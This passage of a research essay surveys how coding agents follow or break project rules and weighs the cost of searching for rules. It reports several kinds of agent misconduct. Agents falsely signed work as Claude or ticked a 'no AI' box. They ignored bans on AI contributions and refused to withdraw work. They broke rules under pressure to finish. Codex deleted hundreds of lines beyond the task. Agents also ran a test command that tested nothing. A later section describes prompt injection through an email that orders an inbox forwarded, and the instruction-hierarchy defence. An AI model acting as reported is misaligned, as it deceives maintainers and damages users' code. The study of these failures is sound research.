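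Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude. The researchers counted this as a violation, which is why GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% after feedback. A maintainer who only wanted to know whether AI was involved would still have found out. Agents did more damage when they ticked a box in the pull-request template saying no AI had helped.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test whether agents lose track of rules in long or badly organised files. The rule was deliberately trivial and required every new or changed function (a named block of code) to begin with the comment "@tracked". No model ever wrote this comment unless a file told it to. McMillan varied the length of CLAUDE.md from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around within it, split the instructions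 across several files, and in some sessions added a second file that contradicted the rule.

None of these changes had a detectable effect. Compliance stayed between 60% and 68% on the main codebase and model, and the shortest file had the lowest rate. This is some evidence against Anthropic's advice to keep the file under 200 lines, although the test covered one easy rule and could have missed differences of a few points. The kind of task mattered much more, with agents following the rule in 71% of functions when they built a new page and 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar.

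Compliance also fell as a session went on. On average, each further function the agent wrote had 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. A steady decline at the average rate would take an agent from 65% compliance to about 51% ten functions later. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. If that test confirms it, an agent may become less likely to follow a rule during a long task, even when the rule was in the context window from the start, and would have to reread it before submitting.

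Compliance is more sharply split in real projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) matched 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, the agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. If agents forgot rules at random, more instructions should fall in the last group.

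Some of the split comes from having few commits to check. The typical instruction had three relevant commits, and about a quarter had just one, so the result for those had to be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. The checking programs were also unreliable. A reviewer found that only 71% of a sample of them correctly tested what the instruction asked, and the most common fault was treating an example in the file as a strict requirement. That would make some instructions look as if agents never followed them. The study also couldn't cover rules such as "run the linter", because a commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

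### Rules that tell the agent to stop

A *restraint rule* tells an agent to refuse the work, stop or hand over to a person. No agent obeyed one in Yang and colleagues' unaided runs. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution in repositories that ban AI work, but only because it had failed to fix the bug. The samples were small, so 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and 0 out of 9 with one as high as 33.6%. But chance can't explain why the rates stayed so low even after the agents received the text of the ban.

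Yang and colleagues suggest that agents will add to their work but won't undo it, probably because training rewards them for finishing. This fits the runs with feedback, where GPT-5.5 kept its contribution all 30 times a message told it that the project banned AI work and asked it to withdraw. The explanation doesn't fit the runs where the ban was in AGENTS.md from the start, because the agent had nothing to undo.

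A conflict between the user's request and the project's rule better explains those runs. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It tested 12 openly available models on 97 office tasks, set in invented organisations, that no agent could complete without breaking a rule. In one task, a payment still lacked a required signature. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs on average when the user stated it, and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document that the task pointed to. Telling the models to keep going until the job was done raised these figures to 8.5% and 43.6%.

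In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under this pressure, the agent had seen the rule's text before it first used one of the organisation's work tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Such an agent had actual notice of the rule, so there is no need to ask what it should have known.

Some current models can usually follow document rules, however. Without the pressure to finish, six of the 12 broke them in 6.2% of their runs or fewer, while the other six broke them in at least half. DeepSeek V4 Pro was in the better group, at 5.7%, although it never refused banned work for Yang and colleagues until feedback named the ban. The harnesses differed, and so did the amount of work an agent had to give up to comply. Lee and colleagues' agents could do most of the job and leave one item alone, while an agent in a repository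 that bans AI has to give up the whole task. Models may be more likely to follow a rule when it means skipping part of a task rather than all of it.

The test of refusal was also rather strict. No agent submitted anything, so Yang and colleagues counted finished commits and a pull-request description as a submission. But a user might reasonably want a fix for their own copy of the code, and an agent that prepared one while warning that the project wouldn't accept it would have served both the user and the project. Bans are also a minority of AI policies. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examines 281 AI policies, mostly from popular GitHub projects, and finds that 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions.

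Reading guidance does seem to help agents a little in following rules about permission. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care for patients. Agents that had read the guidance on consent acted without a required permission in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that hadn't. The agents chose whether to read it, so something else about those runs may explain the difference.

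### Rules that exist only in old code reviews

Reviewers often state a rule for the first time when they ask someone to change a pull request, and nobody copies it into a guide. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected such requirements from past reviews. For example, a reviewer of the Python library Pydantic objected that a working change would break other people's code and suggested a compatible design. The researchers then planted bugs in 75 other projects where similar requirements made sense. They created 303 tasks this way, each with one test for the fix and another for the requirement.

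The requirement came from a different project, so an agent couldn't have found it by searching. Four models nevertheless met it in about half of their working repairs (360 of roughly 706) without being told, presumably through general good practice. When the researchers put the requirement in the prompt, the models met it in 423 of 644 working repairs. They broke it in the remaining third, much as the agents in SWE-CC did with rules in a file. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, rose from 54.6% to 70.5%. The three models other than GPT-5.5 also fixed fewer bugs when given the requirement, though each model tried each task only once per condition.

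In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on requirements within the projects they came from. Their benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, links 495 issues in six projects to 1,787 design constraints from review discussions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated at least one applicable constraint in 37.2% of tasks on the harder part of the benchmark. When the researchers gave it the constraints and asked it to revise its work, the rate was still 30.8%, and no other model they tested got below 30%. Language models judged the violations and agreed with human experts about 81% of the time, so the six-point improvement is weak evidence at best that providing the constraints helped.

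One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows how much an agent could have learned from a project's history. A bug in Django made database queries return duplicate results. An early fix added a command called distinct(), which passed the tests, but the maintainers reverted it when it failed with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Nearly ten years later, reviewers of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose Exists() instead. An agent given the same bug used distinct() and passed the benchmark's tests.

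The agent could probably have found the failed attempt by searching the project's history for earlier work on the bug. It could not have looked up the reviewers' preference for Exists(), because they expressed it while reviewing the fix that the agent was supposed to write. Yu and colleagues drew some of their constraints from reviews of the pull requests that resolved the issues. An agent that violates one of these constraints may have chosen a worse design, but it didn't miss a rule that was already written down.

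## How much searching is worth its cost?

A coding agent can open a contribution guide for a few cents. It would have to read 2,000 files to be sure of finding the payments library's logging ban, and the same search in most libraries would find no such rule. Any duty to look for rules therefore needs a limit. US lawyers often use a formula from a case about a runaway barge to describe the limit on a person's duty to prevent accidents.

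### The barge and the file

In January 1944, a towing company accidentally set a barge called the *Anna C* adrift in New York, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The employee responsible for watching it had gone ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the loss if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* gives the formula as B < P × L, where B is the burden, P the probability and L the loss. An owner who skips a precaution is liable if the inequality holds.

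No court has applied this to reading files, but the adaptation is simple. An agent should read a file when

p × v × g × L > c

- p is the chance that the file contains a rule that applies to the task.
- v is the chance that the agent would break the rule without reading it.
- g is the chance that reading the rule makes an agent comply when it would otherwise have broken it.
- L is the loss from a breach, such as the time a maintainer spends dealing with it.
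- c is the cost of reading the file.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Step | p | v | g | L | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open CONTRIBUTING.md | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $20 | $4.32 | $0.05 |
| Open one of 2,000 source files | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $20 | $0.0048 | $0.01 |
| Open the same file when a breach would be very costly | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $50,000 | $12 | $0.01 |
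| Search the library's text for "account number" | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $20 | $0.24 | $0.01 |
| Ask the user one question | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $20 | $4.80 | $2.00 |

Opening the contribution guide is worth 86 times its cost, so the agent should do it even if the estimates are badly wrong. Reading a source file picked at random is worth about half its cost. Reading all 2,000 files would cost $20 and save $9.60 on average, so an exhaustive search isn't worth it.

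That result depends heavily on the size of the loss. With the other numbers unchanged, a source file is worth reading once the average loss exceeds about $42. The average would be that high if one hidden rule in 2,300 protected against a $50,000 loss and the rest against $20 losses.

The chance of breaking the rule, v, matters just as much. Suppose one file in 10,000 contains a rule about logging that costs $50,000 to break. An agent that only corrects a date might have one chance in 1,000 of breaking it, so reading a file is worth 0.2 cents. Once the agent has written a line that logs a whole payment record, v might be 0.6, and reading the same file is worth $1.20. This is close to what inquiry notice requires, since the suspicious act makes the search worthwhile.

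The agent has to estimate p before it opens the file. Judging the agent with hindsight sets p to 1 for the file that contained the rule, which makes reading it look well worth a cent. Perrier's score had the same weakness.

Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's test differs somewhat from the one economists now use. Economists usually compare the cost of a little more care with the extra harm it would prevent. That approach fits an agent reading files one at a time, provided that p means the chance that the next file contains a rule the agent hasn't already seen. If the agent has read the contribution guide, p is zero for a README that only repeats it.

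The $50,000 case is also open to a moral objection. The loss might consist of $5 for each of 10,000 customers whose account numbers end up in the logs. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* criticises the usual practice of adding up losses across people, and proposes comparing burdens and losses in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the one who bears the highest expected loss. On a simple version of this, reading one file saves each customer about a tenth of a cent on average and costs the user a whole cent, so the user may skip it. That seems too lenient here. If the company that runs the library has to compensate all 10,000 customers, it alone bears the full $50,000, and the file is once again worth reading.

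### Searching the text, or asking

A text search covers the whole library but costs only about as much as opening one source file, because it returns only the matching lines. In the table, it has a 5% chance of finding an applicable rule, which makes it worth 24 times its cost. The 5% applies to an agent about to log a payment record, and the chance would be far lower for one that is only fixing a date.

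Asking the user a question uses almost no tokens, but it takes about two minutes of the user's time, which costs $2 at $60 an hour. Lee and colleagues found that agents follow rules stated by a user more reliably than rules they find in a document, so the question has a higher g in the table. Asking is worthwhile when a breach would cost $20. If a breach would cost $5, the saving falls to $1.20, which is less than the $2 cost of asking, so the agent should not interrupt.

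The estimate assumes that the agent asks a specific question, such as whether the logs may contain account numbers, and that the user may well know the answer. A user who is an outside contributor might know no more than the agent, and one who is at lunch will delay the work by an hour.

### An agent that reads and doesn't comply

The table's g of 0.4 for reading a file may be too high. In SWE-CC, supplying the rules raised compliance by about nine points, preventing roughly a fifth of the breaches. With a g of 0.2, reading the contribution guide is still worth $2.16, but reading a source file is worth only a quarter of its cost. For restraint rules, which agents have often ignored even with the text in front of them, g is close to zero, and so is the value of finding the rule.

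If agents ignore a ban on AI contributions, a harness developer should block the submission instead of paying for the agents to read more.

As a standard for blame, though, a low g has an odd result, because an agent that ignored everything it read would have no duty to read anything. We can fix this by asking what reading would have been worth to an agent that follows the rules it finds, which means setting g to 1. The guide is then worth $10.80. But a source file is worth 1.2 cents, slightly more than it costs to read, so the exhaustive search is now worth its cost too. Whether the agent should have read the whole library therefore depends on whose g we use, at least with numbers this close.

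### When one find is enough

The reading inequality doesn't determine which file to open first. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a related problem, in which a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best reward she finds.

Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening takes no time, the reservation price z satisfies

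c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here x is the reward in the box and c is the fee. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counting shortfalls as zero. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

It can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company needs one new production process and can develop either of two. The first costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. After discounting for the delay, the first is worth 55.5 on its own and the second 19.7. But the company does slightly better by trying the second first (56.3 against 55.9), because a big success would end the search, and if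 it fails, the company can still develop the safer process.

Weitzman's model fits some of an agent's searches. Suppose an agent wants the command that runs the tests, that several files might contain it, and that knowing it is worth $2. When every success is worth the same amount R, Weitzman's formula reduces to z = R − c/p, where c is the cost of reading a file and p is the chance that it contains the command. If the README has a 50% chance and costs 3 cents to read, its reservation price is $1.94. A contribution guide with a 70% chance and a cost of 5 cents has a reservation price of $1.93. For a random source file with one chance in 1,000 and a cost of one cent, it is −$8. The agent should start with the README, go on to the guide if necessary, stop as soon as it has the command, and never open source files at random.

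An agent has to follow all of a project's binding rules, so it can't stop searching once it has found the best one. Finding the rule about tests doesn't make it any less valuable to find the rule about disclosing AI help. In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber studied searches where everything the searcher finds can count, such as a student who benefits from every course she takes while choosing a main subject. They proved that a natural extension of Weitzman's rule is the best strategy for all possible costs and rewards only if the problem is equivalent to one of Weitzman's original kind.

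If the losses from different breaches simply add up, and no file gives clues about any other, the agent doesn't need a stopping rule. It can use the reading inequality to decide whether to read each file separately, in any order.

Files do give clues about one another, however. If a contribution guide links to a logging policy, the chance that the policy contains an applicable rule rises from almost nothing to near certainty. Weitzman expected that opening boxes that reveal something about the others would be worthwhile, though he saw no simple rule for how worthwhile. An agent therefore has reason to begin with the customary places even when it doubts that they contain many rules themselves. His model also leaves out giving up on a box halfway and opening several at once. An agent can easily do both, by reading only the first 20 lines of a file or running searches in parallel.

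A single rule can still make further searching unnecessary. For example, if the contribution guide forbids AI-written changes, an agent preparing a pull request has no reason to look up the commit message format.

### Paying to learn the rule

So far the calculation has counted everyone's losses, but people who pay for a search mostly consider their own. In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) asked whether people buy too much advice about their liability for something they plan to do. Under strict liability, where people pay for the harm they cause even if they weren't at fault, they buy the right amount. Under negligence they buy too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that this happens because people who meet the standard of care avoid liability.

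Suppose, for example, that a pull request causes $20 of trouble on average if the contributor skips the required tests, and $15 if they run them, since the tests miss some bugs. If running the tests costs nothing, learning about the rule prevents $5 of trouble. A contributor who has to pay for all the trouble they cause would spend up to $5 on finding the rule. A contributor who pays only when at fault would spend up to $20, because once they know the rule they can run the tests and pay nothing. Of the $20 they save, $15 is a cost shifted to the maintainers.

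A standard that blames agents only for careless searching is a kind of negligence rule. If it carried heavy penalties, harness developers might make their agents open hundreds of files just to leave a record of diligence. That danger is remote at the moment because nobody bills a contributor for a missing disclosure, and harness developers are affected even less. The incentive to search is probably too weak.

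The result also depends on what the negligence standard covers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe later work by Shavell on several versions of negligence, some of which cover the decision to become informed as well as the care taken. He concluded that only some versions lead people to gather the right amount of information. A duty to look for project rules would cover the search itself, so the 1992 result may not apply. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to gather information, because someone insured against a loss has less reason to learn how likely it is.

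Kaplow and Shavell found that advice about the mistakes courts are likely to make is excessive under both liability rules. The equivalent for an agent would be searching old pull requests to learn which rules reviewers forget to check. That might save the contributor some work, but it doesn't help the project.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle also stress that information about risk is valuable only if people get it before they act. For many project rules, code review makes learning late less of a problem, because a contributor who learns about the disclosure rule from a reviewer can still edit the pull request. But review doesn't help with account numbers that are already in the logs.

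### What instruction files add to the bill

The table's price of one cent per source file is plausible. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so the user pays for a file again each time, usually at a discount because the provider has cached the text. Suppose new text costs $3 per million tokens and cached text a tenth of that. A 1,000-token file then costs 0.3 cents when the agent opens it and 0.03 cents at every later step, or about one cent in total if 23 steps remain. An agent that reads the contribution guide just before submitting avoids most of the repeat charges, but may have to redo work if the guide has a rule about design.

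Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured the cost of instruction files. They ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such files. The agents tried each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file written by a language model. The researchers also tested model-written files on 300 tasks from popular repositories that had no instruction files.

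| Model | Cost per task with no file | With the developers' file | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.30 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.54 | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.19 | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | 15% |

Developers' files raised costs by 19% on average. The paper gives 19% as the maximum, but its cost figures show a larger rise for GPT-5.2. Model-written files raised costs by 20% on the popular repositories and 23% on the others, which is closer to the paper's headline figure of over 20%.

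The developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, and the model-written ones lowered it slightly. Either change could easily be due to chance. The paper's interpretation of these results has changed between versions, and the latest version concludes that instruction files make no significant difference to success.

The extra cost came mostly from agents following the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. When the instructions mentioned a tool made for that repository, agents used it 2.5 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. The length of the instruction file had no clear effect on cost. But when the researchers deleted the testing instructions from model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the 138 tasks and 16% on the 300, and its success rate did not change significantly.

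So most of the increase came from obeying rules, not from reading them. Anyone judging a search should count the two separately. The maintainers have already decided that the tests are worth running, so the expense of running them doesn't excuse an agent from checking whether it must. Vague wording also adds to the cost, because an agent told to "test adequately" has to work out which tests that means. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, points out that precise rules usually cost more to write, while general standards cost more to interpret for people deciding how to act.

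The study counted a task as solved if the code passed the tests, so an agent that failed to disclose AI help would have scored as well as one that disclosed it. The results therefore don't show that reading rules is a waste of money. The developers' files added only 1 to 16 cents per task. If a breach costs $20, a file that adds 16 cents pays for itself by preventing one breach in 125 tasks.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026). They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the model wrote 17% fewer tokens. The median total, including the tokens the model read, rose by 1.3%, though the mean total fell by 10%.

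Lulla and colleagues didn't report costs in dollars, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The mean cost per task fell by about 14%, assuming that cached text costs a tenth as much as new input, that output costs eight times as much as new input, and that their input figure already includes the cached text. A few very expensive runs without the file account for much of that drop.

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Lulla and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.2 in Codex, and GPT-5.2 in Codex had the largest cost increase in Gloaguen and colleagues' study, although that estimate is very uncertain. The tasks and files differed more. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, whereas changes in the other study averaged 119 lines and reached nearly 2,000. Lulla and colleagues also chose projects whose AGENTS.md described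 the architecture and conventions, which might save an agent some unnecessary searching. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that even one short, specific command can lower the total cost by preventing failed exploration.

Lulla and colleagues also didn't test whether the code worked. They inspected 50 of the results and found real attempts at the task, but an agent that stopped before fixing everything would still have looked efficient. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents worked in repositories where the tests ran, and running them was a large part of the extra cost. An instruction file can plausibly save money by telling the agent where to look and add cost by requiring more checks. Which effect is larger would depend on what the file contains.

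A smaller study supports the finding on task success. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories, for a total of 288 runs, and found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness. The sample could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. Agents mostly failed because they chose the wrong design or connected the parts incorrectly, and an instruction file wouldn't have told them how to do better. The two agents also struggled with different tasks. A file can change the result only on a task that an agent almost solves, so studies that use different agents may disagree for that reason alone.

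### Room in the context window

Reading also takes up context that the agent may need for other things. A 5,000-token contribution guide fills 2.5% of a 200,000-token context window. The payments library's two million tokens would fill that window ten times over, so an agent that read the whole library would have to drop or summarise most of it.

*ContextRender* (2026) measures how often the complete result of an earlier step is still in the context window when the agent uses that information again. The same measure could show whether a rule the agent read at the start is still there when it writes the pull request.

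Instruction files of ordinary size seem to do little harm by crowding the context window. Gloaguen and colleagues found no link between length and the agent's success for files of up to about 2,000 words, and McMillan found no link between length and compliance. Reading many source files could do more harm, because the harness might compress the conversation and leave out the exact wording of a rule. Gloaguen and colleagues set one of their harnesses to compress the conversation when it reached 60% of a 256,000-token window. Reading about 150 source files of 1,000 tokens each would trigger that before the agent had written any code.

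The reading inequality can include crowding as part of c. Suppose reading 100 source files costs a dollar and lowers the chance of a correct fix by one percentage point, and the fix is worth $50. Crowding then adds 50 cents to the cost of the search.

A harness can avoid much of this by having a second agent, with its own context window, do the reading and pass on only the rules it finds. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, Claude Code could already send a smaller model to explore the repository. If the smaller model cost a third as much, or if several sessions shared the cost of one search, reading a source file would cost a third of a cent. In the table, reading a file is worth nearly half a cent, so reading the whole library would be worth the cost even with $20 losses and a g of 0.4.

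## What if the rule found is out of date, contradicted or not the project's own?

An agent that can easily search a whole library will find more rules, including some that it shouldn't follow. A person can have notice of a text that doesn't bind them. If Cara looks up the house she wants to buy from Ben and finds a recorded mortgage, she has notice of it, but it doesn't bind her if someone forged Ben's signature, if it covers a different house, or if Ben has already paid it off. A coding agent that finds an apparent project rule faces similar questions about whether someone with authority over the project wrote it, whether it covers the task, and whether it is still in force.

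### Who wrote it

A language model receives the user's request, the project's files and any web pages it opens as text in one context window. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as their developer's instructions. In one example, a user asks an assistant to read their latest email, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to someone else, and the assistant obeys. Security researchers call this kind of attack *prompt injection*.

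Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank their sources, with the application developer's messages first, the user's second and text returned by tools last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore one that doesn't. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations with planted instructions, teaching it to answer as if it had never seen those instructions. For web browsing, they treated every instruction on a page as one to ignore. But they warned that a model that never followed lower-ranked text would be much less useful. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels.

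The ranking doesn't suit repositories very well. When a harness loads AGENTS.md, the text arrives in a user message, as an instruction. When the agent opens CONTRIBUTING.md, the text arrives as tool output, which ranks lowest, even though the same maintainers may have written both files. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues' models broke rules in documents far more often than rules stated by the user.

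OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool output no authority by default but lets users delegate authority to it without saying so. For example, when a user asks for a new feature, the model should follow instructions in AGENTS and README files and in relevant code comments. This provision is in the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it in their summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions.

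OpenAI says a model should ignore an instruction in tool output if it is clearly unrelated to the task, and follow it if the user clearly intends that and the risk is low. If the user might intend it but it could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. The model should also consider where the text came from, trusting an AGENTS.md in the current folder more than a file called stuff.txt among the user's downloads, and not trusting a random web page at all.

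*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, is less specific about repositories. Under it, Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not as commands, but should also respect standards that users care about and haven't mentioned. For a user who wants a pull request accepted, the disclosure rule in CONTRIBUTING.md is useful information. Both companies' documents lead to the same result in an ordinary case like this, and in both the rule's authority comes from the user.

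Models need some limit on which instructions they obey, because anyone can write an instruction in a bug report or a package that a project uses, and some people plant them to misuse agents. An agent that obeyed everything it found would become easier to mislead the more it read. An agent that is expected to read widely should therefore also be expected to check where each instruction came from.

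It is usually easy to check whether a rule is the project's own. If the rule is in the project's main version, someone with permission to change the project accepted it, and the history shows who and when. A comment on a bug report or a file in an unmerged pull request has not been accepted in this way. A harness loading a file proves little, because harnesses choose files by name and location. A user who downloads a stranger's repository may never have read its AGENTS.md. An instruction there to run the tests is plausible whoever wrote it, but an instruction to send the user's files somewhere is not a rule about contributing, and the agent needs the user's explicit approval to follow it.

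### What it covers

Some of the rules an agent finds belong to a different project. Suppose the payments library contains a copy of an outside date package, including its CONTRIBUTING.md, which requires contributors to sign an agreement with a foundation. A search by file name would return both that guide and the library's own, but only the library's guide applies to a pull request sent to the library.

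Instruction files within one project can also overlap. Suppose the library's top-level AGENTS.md requires running all the tests, while an AGENTS.md in the reports folder requires only that folder's tests, because the full set takes two hours. For a change inside the reports folder, the agent should follow the folder's file, since its author was writing about that folder and probably knew the general rule. For the same reason, lawyers often read a specific provision as an exception to a general one. The date fix is outside the folder, so it still needs all the tests.

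This approach works less well when the general rule is a prohibition meant to have no exceptions. If the top-level file bans account numbers from all the library's logs, and a folder's file tells developers to log complete requests while debugging, the agent shouldn't treat the folder's file as permission to log account numbers. It can probably follow both rules by logging the requests with the account numbers masked.

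Sometimes neither file is more specific. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, aghub, where one instruction file directs developers to a folder that has moved, while another gives the new location. *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code* (Brown, 2026) reports a similar conflict in a personal set-up, where one file banned an old note-keeping tool but a second file and an automatic script still told the agent to update it. The agent obeyed the ban, but Brown suspects it did so because the ban was in capital letters and in the more prominent file. Nothing in front of the agent showed which instruction was newer. In a repository, an agent can often find out by checking when each line was last changed.

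### When the file and the code disagree

Many instruction files are probably out of date in places. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were added. They also cite a check of 356 public repositories, which found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of them.

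To see what agents do with outdated rules, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one set of conventions and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might require print for status messages while the code used logging. They asked agents to add a feature that involved four or five such choices, without mentioning conventions. They covered 16 kinds of choice and, in about half the projects, swapped the conventions between the file and the code, so that an agent's general tendency to use logging, for example, wouldn't favour either result.

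They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project four times, twice with the project as it stood and twice with a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The added sentence told the agent to follow the existing code's conventions when documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency.

| Result | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex, no sentence | Codex, with sentence |
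|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code usually noticed the conflict, reported it and followed the file anyway. In one reply it faulted the code, saying that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md". Money and configuration were the only kinds of choice in which it followed the file less than half the time.

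Codex did more damage. In the 20 runs where it rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those runs. The user had asked only for a new feature, and OpenAI wants its models to minimize side effects, so the rewrites are hard to defend even if the file was right. With the sentence in place, the tests passed in every run of both agents.

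Xu and Wu attribute the results to the instruction hierarchy, because the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code reaches it as tool output. The success of the sentence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A better test would deliver the same outdated line once in an instruction file and once in a document that the agent has to open. The agents may also have assumed that the written rule was a deliberate decision and that the team hadn't yet updated the code.

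That would be a reasonable guess. The researchers knew that the file was outdated, but an agent can't tell this just from a file that requires print and modules that use logging. So I wouldn't count every choice that matched the file as a mistake. Claude Code usually followed the file and reported the conflict, which at least lets the user correct it. In 60 of its 80 runs without the sentence, Codex neither rewrote the code nor mentioned a conflict, so the user would have had to discover it some other way.

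### An outdated command for a rule still in force

Some outdated instructions are easier to recognise because they refer to things that no longer exist. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three examples from active projects: a test command, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. Each had been correct until the code moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, fixed 22 small bugs with the outdated instruction left as it was, corrected or removed, across 732 runs.

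| Outdated line | Used the old path, line left as it was | Line removed | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 runs | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

None of the tasks required the file named in the code-location line, which is probably why no agent looked for it. The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions. In 130 of the 133 runs where they used the old path, they then found the current location, with a median of two steps to recover.

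The outdated test command was more worrying, because its failure looked like a success. It named a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. But the agents passed its output through a second command that shortens long text, and the system reported that the second command succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing, though Sonnet usually went on to run the real tests.

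Suppose the payments library's AGENTS.md says to run all the tests and gives a command like this one. The requirement still applies even though the command is out of date. An agent that runs the command, sees that no tests ran and submits its change anyway has broken the rule. Using the exact command in the file is no excuse, because the purpose of the rule is obvious and the tests are easy to find.

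The agents told the user about the outdated line in only 21 of those 133 runs. None suggested correcting it, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the user had asked for a bug fix. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily to fix them, and an outdated instruction is similar. Saying nothing is harder to excuse, because the next session will load the same line. (Who should keep the files current is a separate question.)

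The study covered only three cases and two models from one company, so its rates may not apply elsewhere.

### What existing code proves

Consistent code is decent evidence of an unwritten rule when there is no written one. If all 40 modules that handle dates in the payments library store them in the same format, a careful contributor would do the same. The evidence is stronger if reviewers have recently accepted code that follows the pattern.

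Agents may not read this evidence very well. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better of two practices in every decision when a written standard agreed with the code, but in only 33% when there was no standard. When the standard prescribed the worse practice, they never chose the better one. So correcting an outdated rule may help more than deleting it and leaving agents to learn from the code.

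When the code and the instruction file conflict, the code may be the one that is out of date. Brown, whose company sells a tool for recording team decisions, points out that Xu and Wu tested only cases where the file was outdated. During a move from print to logging, for example, the file may correctly require logging while most modules still use print. An agent that always followed the code would then add more print calls that need replacing. Brown suggests stating in the file that it takes precedence over the code on logging until the move is finished.

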